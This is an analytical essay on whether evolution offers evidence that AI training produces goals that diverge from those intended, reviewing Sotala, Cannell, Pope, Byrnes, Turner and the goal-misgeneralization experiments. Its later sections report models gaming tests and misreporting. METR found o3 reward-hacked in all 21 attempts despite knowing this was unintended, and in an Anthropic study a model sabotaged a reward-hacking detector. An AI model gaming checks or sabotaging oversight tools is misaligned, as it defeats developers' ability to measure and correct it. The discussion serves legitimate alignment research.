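Sotala (2023), in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, rejects the first premise. When soot blackened English cities during the Industrial Revolution, dark peppered moths were harder for birds to see and became common. When the air cleared, pale moths took over again. Sotala argues that the target of selection was darkness and later paleness, and that fitness only measures how strong the selection was. Similarly, a breeder who keeps the palest moths raises the fitness of genes for paleness, but it would be odd to say the breeder is selecting for fitness.

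Natural selection can favour a trait, then stop favouring it, then favour it again. Bacteria that make both a poison and its antidote can wipe out their rivals. Once all the survivors are immune, making the poison wastes energy, so bacteria that make only the antidote take over. With no poison around, making the antidote wastes energy too, and bacteria that make neither spread until making the poison is an advantage again. By contrast, developers can apply the same standard throughout training, so Sotala thinks an AI system is more likely to end up with the goal they selected for.

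But the moths' colour changed for a constant reason: moths that were hard to see survived. So it is reasonable to say that selection favoured survival and reproduction all along. A constant standard doesn't solve the problem either. If the standard is good behaviour in training, it favours every goal that leads to such behaviour, including goals that would lead to quite different behaviour elsewhere.

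Sotala also thinks the second premise is misleading. People still want sex and children, and they still protect the children they have. Foragers kept their families small long before modern contraception, sometimes by infanticide or neglect, and farmers had larger families because children were useful on a farm. So small modern families may come from the same evolved preferences.

A defender of the argument can accept most of this, because the argument can still hold if the same drives now have different results. Suppose an AI system's underlying goal is to win approval. It might behave well while honest work is the only way to get approval, and badly once it learns to deceive people, even though its goal hasn't changed.

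### Whether human numbers count as success

Jacob Cannell accepts that natural selection had a target and argues that humans hit it. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), he points out that humans are more than 10,000 times as numerous as a typical great ape species. He adds that if intelligence tended to break the link between desire and reproduction, we might expect to find the ruins of earlier intelligent species that died out.

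The missing ruins are weak evidence, because we would find none if no other species had ever become intelligent enough to build anything. The population figure, like Katja Grace's figures, doesn't measure what selection favours. A commenter on Cannell's essay describes a gene that helps its carriers at everyone's expense. For example, suppose each pair of animals raises two young to adulthood before the gene appears. Carriers always raise 10% more young than non-carriers, but the gene reduces the number everyone raises, by 30% once all the animals carry it. The gene spreads through the whole species, even though each pair then raises only $2 \times 1.1 \times 0.7 = 1.54$ young and the population shrinks.

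Cannell replies that selection also works between species, and that humans aren't a failure by any reasonable measure. Humans have succeeded if failure means extinction, but people could raise far more children than they do, and developers want more from an AI system than that it avoid complete disaster.

Byrnes thinks the question of whether evolution succeeded with humans has no answer. He imagines a designer called Ev who built the first humans to have high fitness, left them alone for 100,000 years, and then came back. Many different purposes would have led her to the same design, so we can't say whether she would be pleased with us. But she would certainly be surprised, for instance, that some people take drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them. AI developers might be similarly surprised by their systems, and some of the surprises could be dangerous.

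### Two levels of learning

The most influential objection is to the fourth premise. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, points out that two very different processes produce people. Selection shapes genes, which set up a brain's learning rules and inborn rewards. The brain then learns from those rewards throughout life. If it makes a conservative two updates a second, that is about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years, while selection takes a single step. AI training, by contrast, directly adjusts the network that produces the behaviour. Pope concludes that people's indifference to fitness results from the two-level arrangement and provides no evidence about AI training.

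He also denies that modern people are an example of a trained system in a new environment. The brain of a child who grows up with ice cream learned from scratch in the modern world, so the child and a hunter-gatherer are separate "training runs" with different data.

Pope explains humanity's sudden rise in much the same way. Most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies. Once people could pass on even a ten-thousandth of what they had learned, culture could advance about 100,000 times faster than genes. Pope argues that AI developers have no comparable body of lost learning to recover. To repeat evolution's result, he says, they would have to build a learner whose rewards don't include human values, give it about a billion times more optimisation than the process that designed it, and leave it unsupervised, which he considers plainly reckless.

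*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects to Pope's claim that, because evolution and AI training work by different mechanisms, evolution should play no part in forecasts about AI. That standard would rule out almost every argument from past cases, because the mechanisms always differ somewhere. This is a good reason not to dismiss evolution completely, but it doesn't show that the two mechanisms are alike.

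Contraception is also a partial answer to the point about separate training runs. When the pill came on the market in 1960, many of the women who began taking it were already adults. They had grown up without it and used it to get what they already wanted. Pope could correctly reply that adults keep learning, but future AI systems might too.

Byrnes agrees with Pope that natural selection is a poor model of training but draws a less comforting conclusion. He had already argued in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021) that natural selection corresponds to the engineers, the genome to the code they write, and what a person learns in one lifetime to training.

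| Comparison | What corresponds to training | What corresponds to the trained system | What corresponds to the developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Selection over many generations | The human mind | Nobody |
| Lifetime learning | Learning from inborn rewards | An adult | Natural selection, or Ev |
| Selective breeding | Choosing which animals breed | A dog | The breeder |

In the second row, goals can go wrong in two places. The inborn rewards can fail to match fitness, as sweetness does, and an adult can come to want something other than those rewards. An AI developer faces both problems, since the reward may not capture what the developer wants, and the system may not come to want the reward. Replacing evolution with lifetime learning therefore changes the argument but doesn't refute it.

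Byrnes concedes that developers have one great advantage over Ev because they can watch their systems. He doubts that testing before release will be enough, since a system that keeps inventing things will meet situations nobody tested. Supervising the system while it works could help much more, but people would have to keep up with it to correct it at each step, and he is sceptical that they will if it makes discoveries on its own.

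### Replies since the book

Yudkowsky and Soares anticipated the point about mechanisms in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* (2025), part of the book's online supplement. They grant that natural selection has to build a whole brain from about 750 megabytes of genes. Gradient descent sets every parameter directly. The parameters of Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model that Meta released in 2024, take up about 810 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits each, roughly a thousand times as much as the genes.

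Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the larger capacity of networks makes them less likely than humans to care about others. Our ancestors benefited from seeming like good friends. A small genome can't hold instructions for every occasion on which faking friendship would help, so the simplest solution was often for people to really care about their friends. A large network has room for enormous numbers of separate patterns, so it could learn to act kindly wherever training rewarded that, without caring about anyone.

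*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a reply to the book, draws the opposite conclusion from the same difference. A genome contains no concept of inclusive fitness, so selection couldn't easily make people want it. A language model can explain inclusive fitness and describe in detail what people want, so training could attach the model's motives to that description. The reply admits that understanding what people want doesn't guarantee acting on it.

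Our ancestors had no concept of genes, but that can't fully explain human goals. They did understand grandchildren, and selection still didn't make having grandchildren their overriding aim.

The same reply proposes dog breeding as a model. Like AI developers, breeders choose both the conditions their animals live in and the behaviour they select for. Dogs have lower levels of a stress hormone than wolves, and many breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted. Developers also have an advantage over parents, who can't stop a child from finding cruelty rewarding.

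But people who choose what to reward can still reward something they didn't intend. Poultry breeders who select the best layers from shared cages can end up with aggressive hens, because a hen can lay more eggs by bullying her cage-mates away from the food. Gentle dogs also have very few options, so their behavior may not show what they would do with more. *Selective breeding* itself gives the hypothetical example of superintelligent dogs that replace humanity with owners who love them more.

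Both sides agree that gradient descent can store far more detail than a genome can. They disagree about whether that capacity will be used to learn what people want or to learn countless ways of seeming to want it. Evidence from evolution can't settle this, because no evolved species was made by gradient descent.

### Whether a learner pursues its reward

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner questioned the assumption that an agent trained by reward will want reward. Reward strengthens whatever processes in the network led to the rewarded action, but the network may never represent reward, let alone seek it. Byrnes says, for example, that he doesn't want to take cocaine, even though it would stimulate his reward circuits.

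*Selective breeding* uses Turner's point against the book. Training favours behaviour that suits the particular situations in training, just as breeding favours behaviour that suits a farm or a home. Complaining that people don't maximise fitness in every possible environment is therefore like complaining that a language model doesn't maximise its reward in every possible environment, which nobody wants it to do.

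This is a good objection to the claim that trained systems will inevitably wirehead, but it doesn't weaken the fifth step of the argument and even gives it some support. If reward doesn't determine what a learner wants, developers who reward good behaviour can't assume that the learner wants to behave well.

Turner's point is also less reassuring for systems that understand how they were trained, because they could work out that a scorer is judging their work and start aiming at the score. Byrnes notes a similar drift in human culture, where most individuals turn down the most direct ways of stimulating their inborn rewards, but societies have over time produced social media, video games and fentanyl.

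### The agent that ran right

Experiments can test the fifth step without appealing to evolution. The classic one is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues. They trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. They rewarded the agent only for touching the coin, but in training the coin was always at the far right of the level. Going for the coin and running to the right-hand end therefore earned the same reward.

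Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. It had kept its abilities but lost the intended goal, which is the combination Soares predicts.

In another of their experiments, an agent earned rewards by opening chests, each of which used up a key. During training there were many chests and few keys, so it always made sense to pick up a key. When the researchers supplied many keys and few chests, the agent went on collecting keys it had no use for, much as people's taste for sugar persists now that sugar is plentiful.

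These experiments avoid Pope's objection, because each involves one trained network in a new environment. But they show only that the failure is possible. The researchers deliberately built training levels in which the same behavior achieved both goals, and when they moved the coin in as few as 2% of those levels, the agent ignored it much less often. The agent also had no way to tell which goal was intended, whereas a language model could read an instruction to get the coin.

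Later in 2022, Rohin Shah, Vikrant Varma and colleagues collected further cases. One agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and learned to do so by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent still followed it and kept losing reward. They also gave a language model examples of solving sums with unknown quantities by asking the user for each missing value. Given a sum with nothing missing, such as 6 + 2, the model asked what 6 was.

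### Reward hacking by language models

In the coin experiment, the reward was right and the agent learned the wrong goal. Language models more often show the reverse problem, reward hacking, in which they exploit a flawed measure of success. In June 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported that OpenAI's model o3 had done this in all 21 of its attempts to make a training program run faster. When METR asked the model ten times whether its method was what the user intended, it said no each time.

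So a system can know what people want and still do something else, much as Scott Alexander can understand what his sex drive evolved for without pursuing that end. This weakens the hope that a system with the right concepts will behave well. But reward hacking alone doesn't support the analogy with evolution, because a model that learned to fool tests for rewards has learned what its training selected for, and its developers rewarded the wrong thing.

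*Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, a study Anthropic published in November 2025, goes further. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a language model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as making a program quit early in a way that the testing software counted as a pass. They then trained the model on real tasks from Anthropic's training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. The model learned to cheat, as they expected.

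At about the same point in training, the model began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. It cooperated with imaginary criminals and reasoned about harmful goals. When the researchers asked it to help write a program for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases. Ordinary safety training on conversations made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved on longer tasks with software tools.

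This is better evidence for the argument than cheating alone, because the model also acquired dispositions its score didn't depend on. It doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training, since the researchers taught the model about the tricks and chose tasks where the tricks would work.

One of the remedies has no counterpart in evolution. When the researchers told the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable, it cheated just as much, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. Their explanation is that the model had learned from human writing to associate cheating with bad character, and permission to cheat broke the association. If so, what a trained system pursues depends partly on what it has learned to associate with its own behaviour. No one would have predicted this from the examples of moths and contraception.

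METR reported in August 2026 that AI agents had seemed mainly motivated during testing to learn how their scorer worked. This would fit both agents that had come to value a high score for its own sake and agents that wanted one only as a means to something else.

### What would settle the disagreement

Most of the disagreement is about the fourth premise, that training shares the features that separated people's goals from fitness. The first two premises need more careful wording but survive Sotala's and Cannell's objections, and hardly anyone disputes that developers train by results. We can't settle the fourth by looking at evolution, because it provides only one example of a highly intelligent species, which differs from a neural network in many ways. That example is reason to take seriously the possibility that trained systems' goals will diverge in a similar way, but it doesn't help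 much in estimating how likely this is.

A system with the intended goal and a system with a close substitute would both behave well in familiar situations, so good behaviour there isn't evidence for either side. Pessimists would gain support if more capable models kept failing in new situations even after varied training, or if remedies like permission to cheat stopped working on them. Optimists would gain support if models that acquired new abilities and options kept acting as their developers intended without further correction.

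A larger version of the coin experiment could test this. Researchers could train language models of several sizes on tasks where the intended goal and a simpler substitute agree in 100%, 99% or 90% of cases. Another team that hadn't seen the results would predict what each model would do when the two goals conflicted. If larger models needed fewer examples of conflict to learn the intended goal, the optimists' case would be much stronger. If they needed just as many, or learned to pursue the intended goal only when they could tell someone was checking, the pessimists would have evidence from language models, which are far closer to the systems they worry about than anything in human history.
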